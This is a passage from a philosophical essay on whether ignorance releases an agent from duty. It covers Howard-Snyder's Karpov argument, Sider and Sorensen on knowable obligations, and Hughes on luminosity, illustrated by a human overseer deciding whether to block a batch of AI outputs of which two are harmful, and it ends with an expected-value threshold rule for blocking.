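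### The Karpov argument

Frances Howard-Snyder argued that it is. Her target was objective consequentialism, the form of objectivism on which one ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, points out that she cannot beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, although she can make each move in many series of moves, at least one of which would beat him. She thinks that we are in the same position with the best consequences. We can perform the acts that would produce them, but we cannot produce them. Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, sets out the argument in steps, which come to this:

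(1) According to objective consequentialism, one ought to produce the best consequences in every situation.

(2) In some situations, one cannot produce the best consequences.

(3) "Ought" implies "can".

(4) So in some situations it is not true that one ought to produce the best consequences, and objective consequentialism is false.

The second premise depends on an account of ability, which Howard-Snyder derives from responsibility. To say that someone ought to do something is to make her responsible for doing it. That makes sense only if doing it is up to her, and it is up to her only if choosing to do it makes it at least very likely that she will. Success need not be guaranteed, since the tennis player Pete Sampras could serve an ace against most opponents, though not every time he chose to. Without a check, an overseer who chooses to block exactly the harmful pair has a 1 in 4,950 chance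 of succeeding, so by this standard she cannot do it.

Andrić mentions another way ignorance might make someone unable to act. According to intellectualism, a contested view about practical knowledge, knowing how to do something means knowing that some particular way of doing it is a way to do it. The overseer doesn't know which pair to block to stop the harm and nothing else. If intellectualism is right, she doesn't know how to block only the harmful outputs, and in everyday speech we usually say that people who don't know how to do something can't do it.

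The overseer might guess the right pair by luck. J. L. Austin thought that a golfer who sinks a difficult putt shows that he was able to. Howard-Snyder denies that succeeding once is enough for ability. She argues that objective consequentialism would gain little even if it were, because the theory would be consistent with "ought" implies "can" only if people guessed the best actions correctly over the long run. She would therefore accept that it had about a one in a billion chance of being true. An overseer without a check would face even longer odds after only three batches, since her chance of guessing right in all three is about 1 in 121 billion.

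### Whether the overseer can block the harmful pair

Erik Carlson's first objection is that we often can produce the best consequences. In *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, Carlson (1999) compares the task with opening a safe without knowing the combination. If the combination is 448-961-5237, you can dial it, as you can dial any ten-digit number, and doing so would open the safe. Carlson therefore suggests a weaker test of ability, which you pass if you would succeed by trying to do the thing under some description, or by trying to do something else by which you would do it. The overseer passes this test because, if she tried to block outputs 17 and 63, she would succeed and would thereby stop exactly the harmful outputs.

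Howard-Snyder answered in her *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999). On Andrić's account, she grants that she could have beaten Karpov in one sense of "can", but denies that this sense matters for obligation. Andrić agrees, and strengthens her reply with an example from Eric Wiland. You cannot write an article that explains how to cure AIDS, although you can type every letter in it. If you could write it, ordinary morality would require you to, because the benefits would be so great. It does not require you to, so you cannot. Carlson's test gives people far more abilities than we normally think they have.

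In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment* (1999), Mozaffar Qizilbash sets a stricter test of ability than Howard-Snyder does. He grants that he is intellectually able to make each of the moves that would beat Karpov at chess, though he does not know which series of moves this is. But he thinks that for something to be up to a person, her choosing to do it must in some sense ensure that she does it, not just make success very likely.

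These standards give different answers when the overseer has imperfect tools. With the quick check from the previous section, which misses one harmful output one time in ten, she would block both harmful outputs 90 per cent of the time. She can block them by Howard-Snyder's standard, but arguably not by Qizilbash's. Now suppose she has only a clue that narrows the suspects to ten outputs. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, so her chance of picking the right pair is 110 times better than before but still only about 2 per cent. Vranas's chess player, who usually loses but still has the ability to win, suggests that a low chance of success doesn't rule out ability. Howard-Snyder herself says at one point that it is enough if trying significantly increases the likelihood of success. So even if ignorance can release an overseer from a duty, it is unclear how much information would restore it.

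### Acts and their descriptions

Carlson also argues that even if Howard-Snyder is right about ability, and there is a sense in which we cannot produce the best consequences, objective consequentialism does not require us to do so in that sense. "Producing the best consequences" can name a type of act that one sets out to perform, or a property that a particular act has whether or not the agent knows it. The objectivist need only claim that some act with this property is the one the agent ought to perform. Dialling 448-961-5237 is such an act, and you can perform it.

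In the batch case, the objectivist would say that the overseer ought to block 17 and 63 and pass the rest. She can do this by pressing buttons. It would not matter that she could not do it under the description "blocking only the harmful outputs", because that description is not part of her duty.

According to Andrić, Howard-Snyder replied with a dilemma. If the duty is to perform whichever act has the property of producing the best consequences, the agent's ignorance still prevents her from doing her duty. If the duty is simply to perform the particular act, objective consequentialism becomes an enormous list of instructions with nothing in common. One person ought to make a certain chess move, another ought to check her e-mail and a third ought to take two steps to the left.

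Andrić thinks Carlson should accept the list and explain what unites it. Objective consequentialism is a claim about what makes acts obligatory, and an explanation of duties need not itself be a duty. On this view, the overseer has a duty to block output 17 and a duty to block output 63, both because the outputs are harmful. The word "harmful" appears in the explanation but not in the duties, so she never has to act on that description.

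Someone may object that the overseer surely ought to do what she ought to do, and that she cannot do this. Andrić replies that "she ought to do what she ought to do" has two readings. It can mean that if she ought to block 17, she ought to block 17, which is trivially true. It can also mean that she ought to block 17 under the description "the act I ought to perform", which is not trivially true. Consequentialists have no reason to accept this second claim, because they usually deny that a person must always be motivated by the thought of producing good results.

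Other forms of objectivism can use the same defence. Andrić imagines someone who opens a door and hurts a person behind it, though all her evidence suggested this would not happen. A rights-based theory can hold that she had a duty not to open the door, because opening it violated that person's right to physical integrity. But it must not also hold that she had a duty not to violate that right, since in the relevant sense she could not have set out to avoid violating it.

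Objectivism is therefore consistent with "ought" implies "can" once we separate acts from their descriptions. But Wiland's example raises a problem for this defence. You can type any given sequence of letters, and some sequence would explain how to cure AIDS. If duties attach to acts under descriptions that people can act on, whatever they know about the results, objectivism seems to imply that you ought to type that sequence now. Few people would accept this, even if assured that nobody would blame them for not doing it.

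The defence also fits an overseer's job less well than it fits a general moral theory. Her employer told her to stop harmful outputs, not to block 17. If her duty comes from that instruction, the description "harmful outputs" seems to be part of the duty. She might comply by luck, but she cannot follow the instruction if she cannot tell which outputs are harmful. An objectivist could reply that someone who promises to pay the winner of a raffle has a duty to pay Ana once Ana wins, even before hearing the result. That is plausible, but the promiser can usually ask who won, while the overseer may have no way to find out which outputs are harmful.

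Andrić thinks that objective consequentialism fails because people do not know which act they ought to perform, not because of the principle that "ought" implies "can". He distinguishes this from not knowing how to perform the act. If he is right, the case against the overseer's duty needs a principle about knowledge, unless knowledge is already part of what "can" means.

### "Can" as "knows enough to"

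In *The Priority of the Epistemic*, Scott Scheall and Parker Crutchfield argue that ignorance can make a duty impossible to fulfil. They hold that if "ought implies can" is to help anyone decide what to do, "can" must mean "deliberately can". A person deliberately can do something if she knows enough, or can learn enough, to do it without relying on luck. They count skills and capacities as knowledge. They reject "possibly can" because some physically possible things, such as volunteering to be flayed alive, could never be duties. They reject "can, with luck" because almost anything can happen with enough luck, and people can rarely tell in advance when luck will help them.

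Scheall and Crutchfield, in *The misplaced, if not erroneous, nature of many obligation attributions* (2025), apply this account to the duties people ascribe to one another. If someone knows nothing about a goal or how to bring it about, saying that she has a duty to achieve it is an error. If she knows something but not enough, her duty extends only as far as her knowledge, and saying without qualification that she ought to achieve the goal is "misplaced". She can have the unqualified duty only if she doesn't need luck to achieve the goal. Suppose a doctor must decide for an unconscious patient and has no idea what the patient would want. However ethical the doctor is, the doctor cannot have a duty to decide as the patient would. Scheall and Crutchfield do not object to conditional duties, such as a duty to follow the patient's wishes as far as one can discover them.

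The overseer knows how to block outputs and knows that two are harmful, but she would need luck to pick out those two. On this account, it is misplaced to say that she ought to block them and pass the rest. She can have a duty to block harmful outputs as far as she can tell them apart, but without the check that duty never requires her to treat one output differently from another. With the check, she can deliberately learn which outputs are harmful, so she can have the full duty.

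Scheall and Crutchfield treat claims about what someone ought to have known in the same way. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg describes a social worker with more than 150 cases, including a foster child who dies. Goldberg thinks she should have known the child was in danger. Scheall and Crutchfield disagree, because she could have discovered the danger only by a lucky guess or by happening to pull the right file. They say that if anyone failed in a duty, it was the government that organised her department. An overseer whose system produces far more output than she can review could make the same defence.

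They go too far in claiming that "can" has no non-epistemic meaning. The claim is plausible only because they count physical capacities as knowledge, and even then it does not cover Vranas's chess player, who lacks an opponent and could not get one by knowing more. Anyone can also, in an ordinary sense, dial 448-961-5237. They prefer "deliberately can" because they want a principle that guides action, but an objectivist who leaves guidance to a theory of rational choice, as Graham does, can deny that the principle must guide action.

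### What people say about ignorant agents

Scheall and Crutchfield also appeal to experiments, reporting that participants who learned how little a decision-maker knew tended not to attribute duties to her that they readily attributed to better-informed people. In related experiments, participants tended not to say that someone ought to know that George Washington was the first US president, or that one should not fart at the dinner table, when the person had no way of learning it. These results come from an unpublished manuscript, and the article gives no sample sizes or statistics, so it is hard to tell how strong the effects were.

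An earlier study, *Ignorance and Moral Judgment* (Crutchfield, Scheall and colleagues, 2023), reports figures on a different question. It presented online participants with versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the standard version, 151 of the 176 participants included in the analysis chose to divert the train. Other versions concealed how many people, if any, were on one or both tracks. In some of these, participants could find out by solving a puzzle, much as the overseer can run the check.

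Ignorance had a statistically significant effect on participants' choices (χ²(7) = 173.31, p < 0.0001). Choices differed from those in the standard version in every case except one, where participants knew how many people were in the train's path but knew nothing about the other track. The researchers counted anyone who ran out of time as having done nothing, which may have affected the results, especially where there was a puzzle to solve. More importantly, participants said what they themselves would do when they lacked information, so the results are some evidence that ignorance changes how people choose, but they don't show whether people think that ignorant people have fewer duties.

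Other evidence points the opposite way. Buckwalter and Turri's *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* reports eight experiments in which participants repeatedly said that people had moral obligations they were unable to fulfil. This held regardless of the type, scope or duration of the inability. People may treat ignorance as more of an excuse than other kinds of inability, and the different results may also reflect different uses of "ought".

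### Ideals, decisions and blame

Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, develops the idea that "ought", like "tall", changes its meaning with the conversation. Someone can be tall for an ordinary person but not for a basketball player. Bradley distinguishes three uses of "ought": to express an ideal, to deliberate or give guidance, and to assign praise or blame. He argues that "ought" implies "can" in deliberation but not when it expresses an ideal. When it assigns blame, it implies "can" unless the agent is to blame for her inability.

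Aurelia, a swimmer, cannot reach a drowning man because sharks would attack her. If she asks herself what to do, saving him is not an answer. But she might truly say from the beach, "I ought to save him, but can't get past the sharks," expressing regret that the best outcome is out of reach. A professor who tells the student at 8:57 to hand in her paper is not giving useful advice, but may be blaming her for having gone to the movies. Bradley uses ideals to explain duties that come with a role. In this sense, even a teacher who cannot explain things clearly ought to do so.

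In this ideal sense, the overseer ought to block 17 and 63 and pass everything else, since that would be the best result. Bradley answers Howard-Snyder's argument in the same way, saying that objective consequentialism can still be a theory of the ideal "ought" even if nobody can tell which act would turn out best. If the question is whether to blame the overseer, she has an excuse unless her inability is her own fault, for example because she deliberately disabled the checking tool.

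This defence may not satisfy objectivists. Nobody disputes that stopping exactly the two harmful outputs would be best. The controversial claim is that the overseer ought to do this when she is deciding, and Bradley accepts that "ought" implies "can" in deliberation. His account focuses on the context-sensitivity of "ought", so it doesn't settle whether the deliberating overseer can stop exactly those two outputs. He agrees that "can" is also context-sensitive, and Howard-Snyder and Carlson disagree about that word.

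### Release without a contrary duty

If Howard-Snyder or Scheall and Crutchfield are right, the overseer has no duty to block only the harmful outputs. Scheall and Crutchfield warn against concluding that she should therefore let everything through. If "ought" implies "can", a person who cannot do something has no duty to do it, but it does not follow that she has a duty not to do it. For example, a person who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, but her inability to swim does not give her a duty to stay out of the water.

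If an overseer says "I couldn't tell which outputs were harmful, so I had to pass them," her conclusion doesn't follow. She would need a separate reason to pass them, and in the batch case blocking is better, because passing everything loses 102 and blocking everything loses nothing.

Howard-Snyder allows that inability can sometimes leave a person with no duty. Andrew Cortens had objected that, by her reasoning, people who cannot find out which moral theory is correct could not do what they ought, and so would have no duty to do it. She replied that such cases are rare, since people can usually work out what they ought to do, and that ignorance is no excuse when it is their own fault. On her view, there may be nothing that someone who really cannot know ought to do, as with a person who is physically incapacitated. The overseer, however, can block the whole batch, and in some versions of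 the case she can run the check, so "ought" implies "can" does not rule out a duty to do either.

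## Whether a duty must be knowable

According to Andrić's defence of objectivism, the overseer has a duty to block output 17, which she can fulfil by pressing a button. But she cannot know that she ought to press it, so Access implies that she has no such duty. In *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, Sider (1995) words the principle as "An act is obligatory only if its agent can know that it is obligatory."

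Sider thinks that the way people excuse themselves supports Access. Someone who does terrible harm by pressing the wrong button can say that she had no way of knowing it was the wrong one, which seems a good excuse. If she has a good excuse, her act doesn't seem wrong, and if it wasn't wrong, she had no duty to refrain from it. The step from "excused" to "not wrong" is doubtful, because an opponent of Access can say that ignorance removes only the blame. Sider is unsure whether every wrong act is blameworthy, so he defends Access without fully committing to it.

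### What the agent must be able to know

The claim that a duty must be knowable can be read in at least three ways. On the duty reading, a person must be able to know that she has the duty. On the grounds reading, she must be able to know the facts that give rise to it. On the act reading, she must be able to know which act would fulfil it.

Someone can meet some of these conditions but not others. A man who borrowed £20 from one of two identical twins knows that he must repay the lender, and he knows why, but he may be unable to find out which twin it was. He passes the duty and grounds readings but fails the act reading. A person could also know, from experience or from a moral authority she knows to be reliable, that acts of a certain type are obligatory without knowing what makes them so, a point Sider credits to Fred Feldman. An overseer could be in this position if a colleague she has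 good reason to trust told her to block output 17 without explaining why.

In the batch case without a check, the overseer knows she has a duty to stop the harmful outputs and let the good ones through, but she doesn't know which buttons to press. She therefore meets the knowability requirement on the duty reading but not on the act reading.

This result depends on how we describe her duty. If we describe it as a duty to block output 17, she cannot know that she has it, and she fails the duty reading as well. Sider's wording does not settle which description to use, because "its agent can know that it is obligatory" may be true of an act under one description and false under another. Carlson and Andrić answered Howard-Snyder with the same distinction between acts and their descriptions.

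### Sorensen's two buttons

Sider was replying to Roy Sorensen, whose *Unknowable Obligations* (1995) opens with an example. You face two buttons. Pushing one will save the city of Greensboro, while pushing the other or doing nothing will destroy it. You have no way of knowing which button is which. Sorensen says that you ought to guess correctly and push the button that saves the city. He then asks whether you have an obligation to push that button. If you do, Access is false.

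A defender of Access will say that you have a duty to push one of the buttons, since you can know that you ought to, but no duty to push the one that works. On this view, if you push the wrong one and Greensboro is destroyed, you have done everything you ought to have done. Some people will find that hard to accept, but a prospectivist would agree, because each button has the same expected value, and a higher one than doing nothing, so you ought to push one and it doesn't matter which.

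The overseer resembles Sorensen's button-pusher in that nothing she can see favours one choice over another, but her chance of guessing correctly is far smaller and she has a safe option. In Greensboro, trying to guess correctly is exactly what a prospectivist recommends, so following Sorensen's answer has no downside. In the batch case, trying to guess the harmful pair is almost the worst thing the overseer can do, since she could block everything or, if the full check is available, run it. "You ought to guess correctly" sounds right in Greensboro partly because guessing is the only sensible thing to do there, and it sounds much worse as an instruction to the overseer. An overseer with time to block only one of two outputs, one of them harmful, would be a closer match for Sorensen's case.

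*Access and Unknowable Obligations*, a later article on the dispute, gives the more extreme example of a person who cannot know that he has any moral duty at all. Access implies that he has none, which the article calls highly implausible. Whether it is implausible seems to depend on why he cannot know. A newborn baby cannot know that she has duties, and hardly anyone thinks that she has them. The implication is more troubling if he is an intelligent adult who has never acquired moral ideas, although a defender of Access could say that he could still work out that he shouldn't hurt people. Sorensen also objects that people could escape their duties by staying ignorant on purpose. This objection matters most when an organisation is deciding which system to install.

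### Background facts

Sorensen also argued that if duties must be knowable, too many other things must be knowable. His example, which Sider discusses, is God's existence. A person must know whether God exists to find out her duties, so if she can always know her duties, she can always know whether God exists. That seems far too much to conclude from a principle about duty.

Sider replies that it depends on what counts as a background fact. If a duty's background facts are the facts that ground it, God's existence matters only if something like the Divine Command Theory is true, which says that our duties come from God's commands. A defender of Access need not accept such a theory. Sorensen's worry can be made more general, though. The true moral theory might make duties depend on an act's effects in the distant future, or on what is going on in other people's minds, which we often cannot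 know. Sider answers that anyone who finds Access attractive will reject any such theory, and will probably prefer one on which right and wrong depend on things internal to the agent, such as her motives and beliefs.

This reply keeps Access consistent, but it also shows that Access can contribute little to an argument against objectivism. Objectivists think that duties depend on the sort of facts that Sider's defender of Access excludes. They will therefore reject Access unless it has some support that they can recognise without first giving up that view.

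Sorensen's argument can also use a broader notion of background facts, which includes anything that must be true for the duty to exist. For example, I can't have a duty to keep a certain promise if the Divine Command Theory is true and God has commanded me not to keep it, so the background facts include the falsity of that hypothesis.

(1) I have a duty to keep the promise.

(2) If Access is true, I can know that I have this duty.

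(3) If I can know that I have it, I can know that the hypothesis about God is false.

(4) I cannot know that the hypothesis is false.

(5) So Access is false.

Sider compares this with a familiar argument for scepticism. According to that argument, if I am reading a paper aloud in Greensboro, I am not a brain in a vat in Rochester. I cannot know that I'm not a brain in a vat, so I cannot know that I am in Greensboro. Sider doesn't know what is wrong with the argument, but he is sure something is, because he knows he is in Greensboro. He concludes that anyone who uses the argument against Access must either show how it differs from the sceptical one or defend scepticism.

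The comparison seems fair. After running the full check, an overseer knows that she ought to block output 17. She would have no such duty if someone had tampered with the check so that it flagged a harmless output, and she may be unable to rule this out. Few people would conclude that she doesn't know what to do. If they were right, the same reasoning would undermine nearly everything she claims to know, and the problem would extend far beyond Access.

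### Borderline duties

Duties can also be indeterminate. If I promise to help a friend "soon", there may be no definite answer to whether I must help her this week. Sorensen argued that Access is incompatible with such indeterminacy.

(1) All duties are knowable.

(2) No indeterminate duty is knowable.

(3) So no indeterminate duty is a duty.

The conclusion is that any obligatory act is definitely obligatory. Sider thinks this is harmless when read carefully, because some acts could still be neither definitely obligatory nor definitely not obligatory, which is all that indeterminacy requires.

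Sorensen has another version that avoids this reply. If it is indeterminate whether I ought to vote, then I cannot know that I ought to, and so by Access I have no duty to vote. So whenever it is indeterminate whether someone has a duty, she definitely has none, and it was not indeterminate after all. Sider objects to the first inference. Because people can know only truths, it assumes that something indeterminate is not true. According to Sider, if it is indeterminate whether I ought to vote, it is also indeterminate whether it is true that I ought to. It may then not be definite that I can know it, but Sorensen needs the stronger claim that I cannot.

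Sider's reply works only on some views of vagueness. Some philosophers hold that borderline cases have a right answer that nobody can discover. On their view, "indeterminate" means something like "unknowable", so Sorensen's step is valid, and Access implies that there is no duty in any borderline case. This would matter to an overseer whenever her instruction is vague. Suppose she can read output 40 and see that it is slightly misleading, but it's unclear whether "slightly misleading" counts as harmful. If there is a hidden right answer and Access is true, she has no duty to block the output. A defender of Access could accept this surprising result and say that an instruction nobody can interpret cannot bind anyone.

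### The argument from guidance

Sider's replies defend Access but give objectivists little reason to accept it. The most common positive argument for Access is that duties are supposed to help people decide what to do.

(1) A duty must be able to guide the deliberation of the person who has it.

(2) A duty that she cannot know about cannot guide her deliberation.

(3) So nobody has a duty that she cannot know about.

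Way and Whiting examine a more demanding version, which goes back at least to Prichard. Its first premise is that if you ought to do something, you are able to do it for the reasons why you ought to do it. Its second premise is that if you are able to do it for those reasons, they fall within your perspective. The conclusion is that your duties depend only on reasons within your perspective. Way and Whiting assume for simplicity that your perspective consists of what you know, and on that assumption the conclusion amounts to Access on the grounds reading.

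They object that "able" has two meanings. When Serena is on a plane and her racket is in the hold, she has the general ability to serve, because she has the skill, but not the specific ability to serve there and then. The overseer has the general ability to block outputs because they are harmful, and she does so whenever she recognises one. She has this ability even if she doesn't know that output 17 is harmful, so it doesn't follow that the reasons for blocking output 17 fall within her perspective. She has the specific ability to block output 17 because it is harmful only if she knows that it is. The argument therefore needs the premise that a duty requires the specific ability to act for the right reasons. Objectivists have no obvious reason to accept this premise, since they can say that duties guide people in the general sense.

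Errol Lord has defended that premise by appealing to credit. A doctor who saves a patient's life by giving him a drug, but only to make room in her pockets, does the right thing and deserves no credit for it. According to Lord, you ought to do something only if you can do it in a way that earns you credit, and you earn credit only by acting for the right reasons.

Way and Whiting answer with a case of their own. A doctor's patient has a painful and fatal disease. She knows that drug A will cure him and that drug B will only relieve the pain. If she tries to give one, she won't be able to give the other. She is in fact unable to give A, though all her evidence suggests that she can. She gives B to relieve the pain. If "ought" implies "can", she had no duty to give A. It's plausible that she ought to give B, since that is the only way she can help. But she deserves no credit for giving B, because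 she thought she could save the patient and chose not to, which seems callous. So she has a duty that she cannot fulfil in a creditworthy way. Supporters of the argument from guidance cannot reply by denying that "ought" implies "can", because their own premise entails it.

They might say instead that the doctor ought to try to give A. Way and Whiting reply that we can imagine her unable even to try. They also give a version in which giving A would be worth 1 and giving B 0.8. On what the doctor knows, she is certain to succeed if she tries to give B and has a 0.7 chance of succeeding if she tries to give A. Trying to give B then has the higher expected value, 0.8 against 0.7, but they think it would still be callous, because she reasonably believes that she can give A. This is less convincing than the original case, because a doctor who prefers a certain 0.8 to a 0.7 chance of 1 is making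 the same kind of choice as Jill, and nobody calls Jill callous for giving the safe drug.

The original case also bears directly on Access. The doctor ought to give B, but she cannot know this, because she has every reason to think that she can give A. An overseer could be similarly wrong about her own abilities. Suppose the full check has flagged output 17, but her block button has failed without any sign of a fault. She cannot block the output, so she has no duty to, but she could still telephone the person it will harm. It seems that she ought to call, although she has no reason to think that a call is needed. A perspectivist who accepts that "ought" implies "can" must either allow this unknowable duty or say that her only duty regarding output 17 is to press a button that does not work.

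### Duties near a threshold

In *Luminosity Failure, Normative Guidance and the Principle 'Ought-Implies-Can'*, Hughes (2018) rejects the idea that duties must be able to guide people. He objects to its use in defending "ought" implies "can", but the argument from guidance for Access also depends on it. He relies on an argument from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that there is almost nothing we are always in a position to know when it is true.

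In one of Hughes's examples, Asha ought to give her patient morphine if he is in extreme pain. Suppose his pain fades over several hours, too slowly for her to notice any difference from one minute to the next. Suppose also that she keeps asking herself whether it is still extreme, so that she knows it is whenever she is in a position to know.

(1) Whenever the patient's pain is extreme, Asha knows that it is.

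(2) If she knows in one minute that his pain is extreme, it is still extreme in the next.

(3) His pain is extreme in the first minute.

(4) So his pain is extreme in every minute, including the last.

By the last minute the patient is comfortable, so one of the premises is false. The second assumes that knowledge needs a margin for error. If his pain stopped being extreme only a minute later, when everything seemed the same to Asha, her belief was correct only by luck. Hughes therefore rejects the first premise. He concludes that at some point the patient is in extreme pain and Asha ought to give him morphine, but she is not in a position to know that she ought to.

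Some philosophers reject the margin for error. Others suspect that the argument is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and that the trouble comes from the vagueness of "extreme". Hughes, following Williamson, replies that the argument works equally well with sharp conditions, such as a temperature above exactly 39 degrees.

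Evidence-relative duties may face this problem too, even if people know their own evidence better than they know a patient's pain. In *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege* (2015), Srinivasan argues that if we don't have privileged access even to our own minds, no norm can always guide our actions and people can blamelessly violate any norm.

A variant of the batch case shows how this could happen to a prospectivist overseer. Suppose she doesn't know how many outputs are harmful. The full check costs 30 and saves 100 for every harmful output it finds, so it is better than passing everything only if her evidence supports expecting more than 0.3 harmful outputs in a batch. Over a year, complaints about the system become rarer, and each day her evidence supports a slightly lower figure. On some day it supports 0.301. She then has an evidence-relative duty to run the check, but she isn't in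 a position to know that she has it, because she cannot tell her evidence from evidence that supports 0.299, on which she ought not to run it.

If Hughes is right, Access is false as Sider words it, for evidence-relative duties as well as fact-relative ones. But defenders of Access can weaken it. In a footnote about the matching principle for blame, Sider suggests replacing "could have known" with "could have had good reason to believe". With the same change, Access would say that someone has a duty only if she can have good reason to believe she has it. Williamson's argument doesn't refute this version in the same way. People can have good reason to believe something false, so Asha's good reason to believe that the pain is extreme does not imply that it will still be extreme a minute later. Hughes accepts that the argument cannot show that people have duties they are not even in a position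 to believe they have.

The weaker principle has lost some support, however. On Hughes's view, a fact guides a person only if it is one of the reasons she acts on, which requires her to know it. If Asha merely believes that she has a duty, only her belief guides her. The same applies to someone who acts on a mere possibility. Hughes writes that, for all he knows, China will top the medal table at the next Olympics, and this may stop him from betting against it. If China does win, he cannot claim afterwards that its victory was among his reasons. Likewise, an overseer who blocks all 100 outputs because two are harmful is guided by what she knows about the batch, not by a fact-relative duty to block output 17. So if duties must be able to guide people in Hughes's sense, good reason to believe that one has a duty is not enough. If they need not, the argument from guidance no longer supports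 Access.

Philip Fox argues from guidance that objectivism is false, without requiring every duty to guide. His first premise is that a normative theory must at least sometimes be able to guide action correctly. His second is that objectivism never can. Cases like Asha's do not count against the first premise, because they show only that guidance sometimes fails. The second premise is harder to believe, because an overseer who has run the full check seems able to block output 17 precisely because it is harmful. Fox defends both premises with an account of guidance that involves correct practical reasoning. An objectivist who thinks that the overseer reasons correctly from the harmfulness of the output will have to reject that account.

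Hughes's objection also matters less for the overseer than for the general principle. The duties that he shows to be unknowable lie close to a threshold. When the evidence supports an estimate of 0.301 harmful outputs, running the check is better than passing everything by only 0.1, so misjudging whether to run it does little harm. Her ignorance of which two outputs are harmful is different. Without a check, her evidence gives output 17 a 2 per cent chance of being harmful, so she has no good reason to believe that she ought to block it in particular. Weakening Access to require only good reason to believe, rather than knowledge, therefore doesn't restore her duty to block output 17.

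### The argument against the duty, reading by reading

Step (1) of the argument that the overseer has no duty to block the harmful outputs was about access. If she has no way to check the outputs, whether the conclusion follows depends on how we read step (1) and how we describe her duty.

On the duty reading, the argument succeeds against separate duties to block 17 and to block 63, but not against a duty to block only the harmful outputs. This makes it harder to combine objectivism with both Access and "ought" implies "can". She cannot know of a duty to block 17 and 63, though she can fulfil it, and on Howard-Snyder's account of ability she cannot fulfil a duty to block only the harmful outputs, though she can know of it.

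The verdicts are the same on the grounds reading. The overseer knows her instructions and knows that two outputs are harmful, which is enough to ground the general duty, but she doesn't know that 17 is harmful. However, step (1) is hard to accept on this reading, because it implies that she has no duty to block 17 after a trusted colleague has told her to, if she can never find out the colleague's reason. Feldman's point about experience and authority counts against step (1) for the same reason.

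Only the act reading supports the argument's conclusion under both descriptions, since she cannot know which buttons to press. But that reading makes step (1) very demanding. With the quick check, which misses a harmful output one time in ten, she would still not know that she was blocking the right outputs, so she would have no duty to stop the harmful ones and pass the rest. The man who borrowed from a twin would have no duty to repay the lender, even though he could pay both and be sure of having done so. Replacing knowledge with good reason to believe solves the problem of the quick check, because the check is usually right. It also suggests, more plausibly, that the man still owes the money and should pay both twins if he can afford to.

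If the overseer has the full check, no reading of Access rules out a duty to block the harmful outputs, because she can find out which ones are harmful. But Access doesn't show that she has this duty before she runs the check, because it states only a necessary condition for having a duty.

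## What an overseer must do when harmful outputs cannot be told apart

Suppose that the overseer in the batch case has no full check, and that her ignorance releases her from having to pick out outputs 17 and 63. She then has no duty to block those two outputs in particular, which are in fact harmful but which she cannot identify. She can still have a duty to block harmful outputs that concerns the outputs as a class, since any of them might be harmful.

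### Particular and class-wide duties

An overseer's duty to block an output is particular if she has it because that output is in fact harmful. It is class-wide if it covers every output of some kind because of the risk each one carries. Surgeons likewise have a class-wide duty to scrub before operating, even though they cannot tell which patients would otherwise become infected.

According to Baum and colleagues, someone who holds a role has an obligation to guard against a type of harm, as drivers must guard against collisions. They imagine that the research-group lead's AI agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. They ask whether the rules she gave the agent protected what her position required her to protect, and whether she inspected its work as carefully as the risks demanded, not whether she foresaw or controlled that message. They are writing about rules people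 set before an agent acts, but the same reasoning applies to an overseer who decides whether to pass or block an output.

The arguments from ignorance do not affect a class-wide duty, because the overseer can block all 100 outputs and knows how many are harmful and how bad the harm is. This duty requires her to block output 17 for the same reason that it requires her to block output 18, which is harmless. If she passes 17 and it does harm, she cannot excuse herself by saying that she had no way of knowing it was harmful, because she didn't need to know that to fulfil her duty.

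An objectivist will not accept that the overseer's overall duty is to block everything, since that wastes 98 good outputs. He could accept it if her only instruction were to stop harm, because blocking everything would then also fulfil her fact-relative duty. But few overseers have only that instruction. An objectivist like Graham can still read what follows as an account of what a conscientious overseer would do.

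### The threshold rule

Whether she has a class-wide duty to block depends on two numbers. Let q be the probability, on her evidence, that an output is harmful, and let L be the loss from passing a harmful output. As before, passing a good output is worth 1 and blocking any output is worth 0. The expected value of passing an output is then

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − q(1 + L)

Blocking is better when this is negative, which gives the rule:

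block when q > 1/(1 + L)

In the original batch case L is 100, so the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. She cannot tell the outputs apart, so q is 2 per cent for each of them. Each output she passes loses 1.02 on average, so she ought to block them all. If harmful outputs are less serious and L is 20, the threshold rises to 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Each output she passes then gains 0.58 on average, so she ought to pass them all, for a total of 58. She knows that two of them are harmful, but the total already includes their harm of 40. Passing and blocking are equally good when L is 49. She ought to block all the outputs if L is higher and pass them all if it is lower.

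Exactly two of the outputs are harmful, so they are not independent, and learning that one is harmless would make the others more likely to be harmful. This does not affect the calculation, because the expected value of the batch is the sum of the expected values of its outputs whether or not they are independent, and the overseer learns nothing about one output while deciding on another.

An overseer who cannot tell harmful outputs from harmless ones should also block either everything or nothing. If she blocks half the outputs at random when L is 100, she expects to lose 51, which is half of what she would lose by passing everything but still worse than blocking everything. If she blocks a few outputs at random when L is 20, perhaps to show that she is doing her job, each block lowers the expected value by 0.58.

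Only the overseer with L = 20 therefore lacks a duty to block. She has no particular duty, because her evidence does not single out 17 and 63, and no class-wide duty, because the risk is worth taking. But if five outputs in each batch were harmful, q would be 5 per cent and she would have to block everything. The performance of AI systems can decline as conditions change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem, known as model drift, among the risks that overseers have to watch for. So an overseer who is right to pass everything this year still has a reason to keep track of how often the system does damage.

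### When the overseer can tell a little

Most overseers have some evidence about which outputs are harmful. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) argue that people who cannot verify a system's outputs need "defeaters", meaning information that the system is unreliable in a specific case. They think that without defeaters, people who depend on a system will make bad decisions when it is wrong. A defeater raises the probability that an output is harmful but does not show that it is.

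Suppose something makes the overseer suspicious of half the harmful outputs and a tenth of the good ones. In an average batch, she flags one of the two harmful outputs and 9.8 of the 98 good ones. The probability that a flagged output is harmful is 1/10.8, or 9.3 per cent. The unflagged outputs are the other harmful one and 88.2 good ones, so the probability that an unflagged output is harmful is 1/89.2, or 1.1 per cent.

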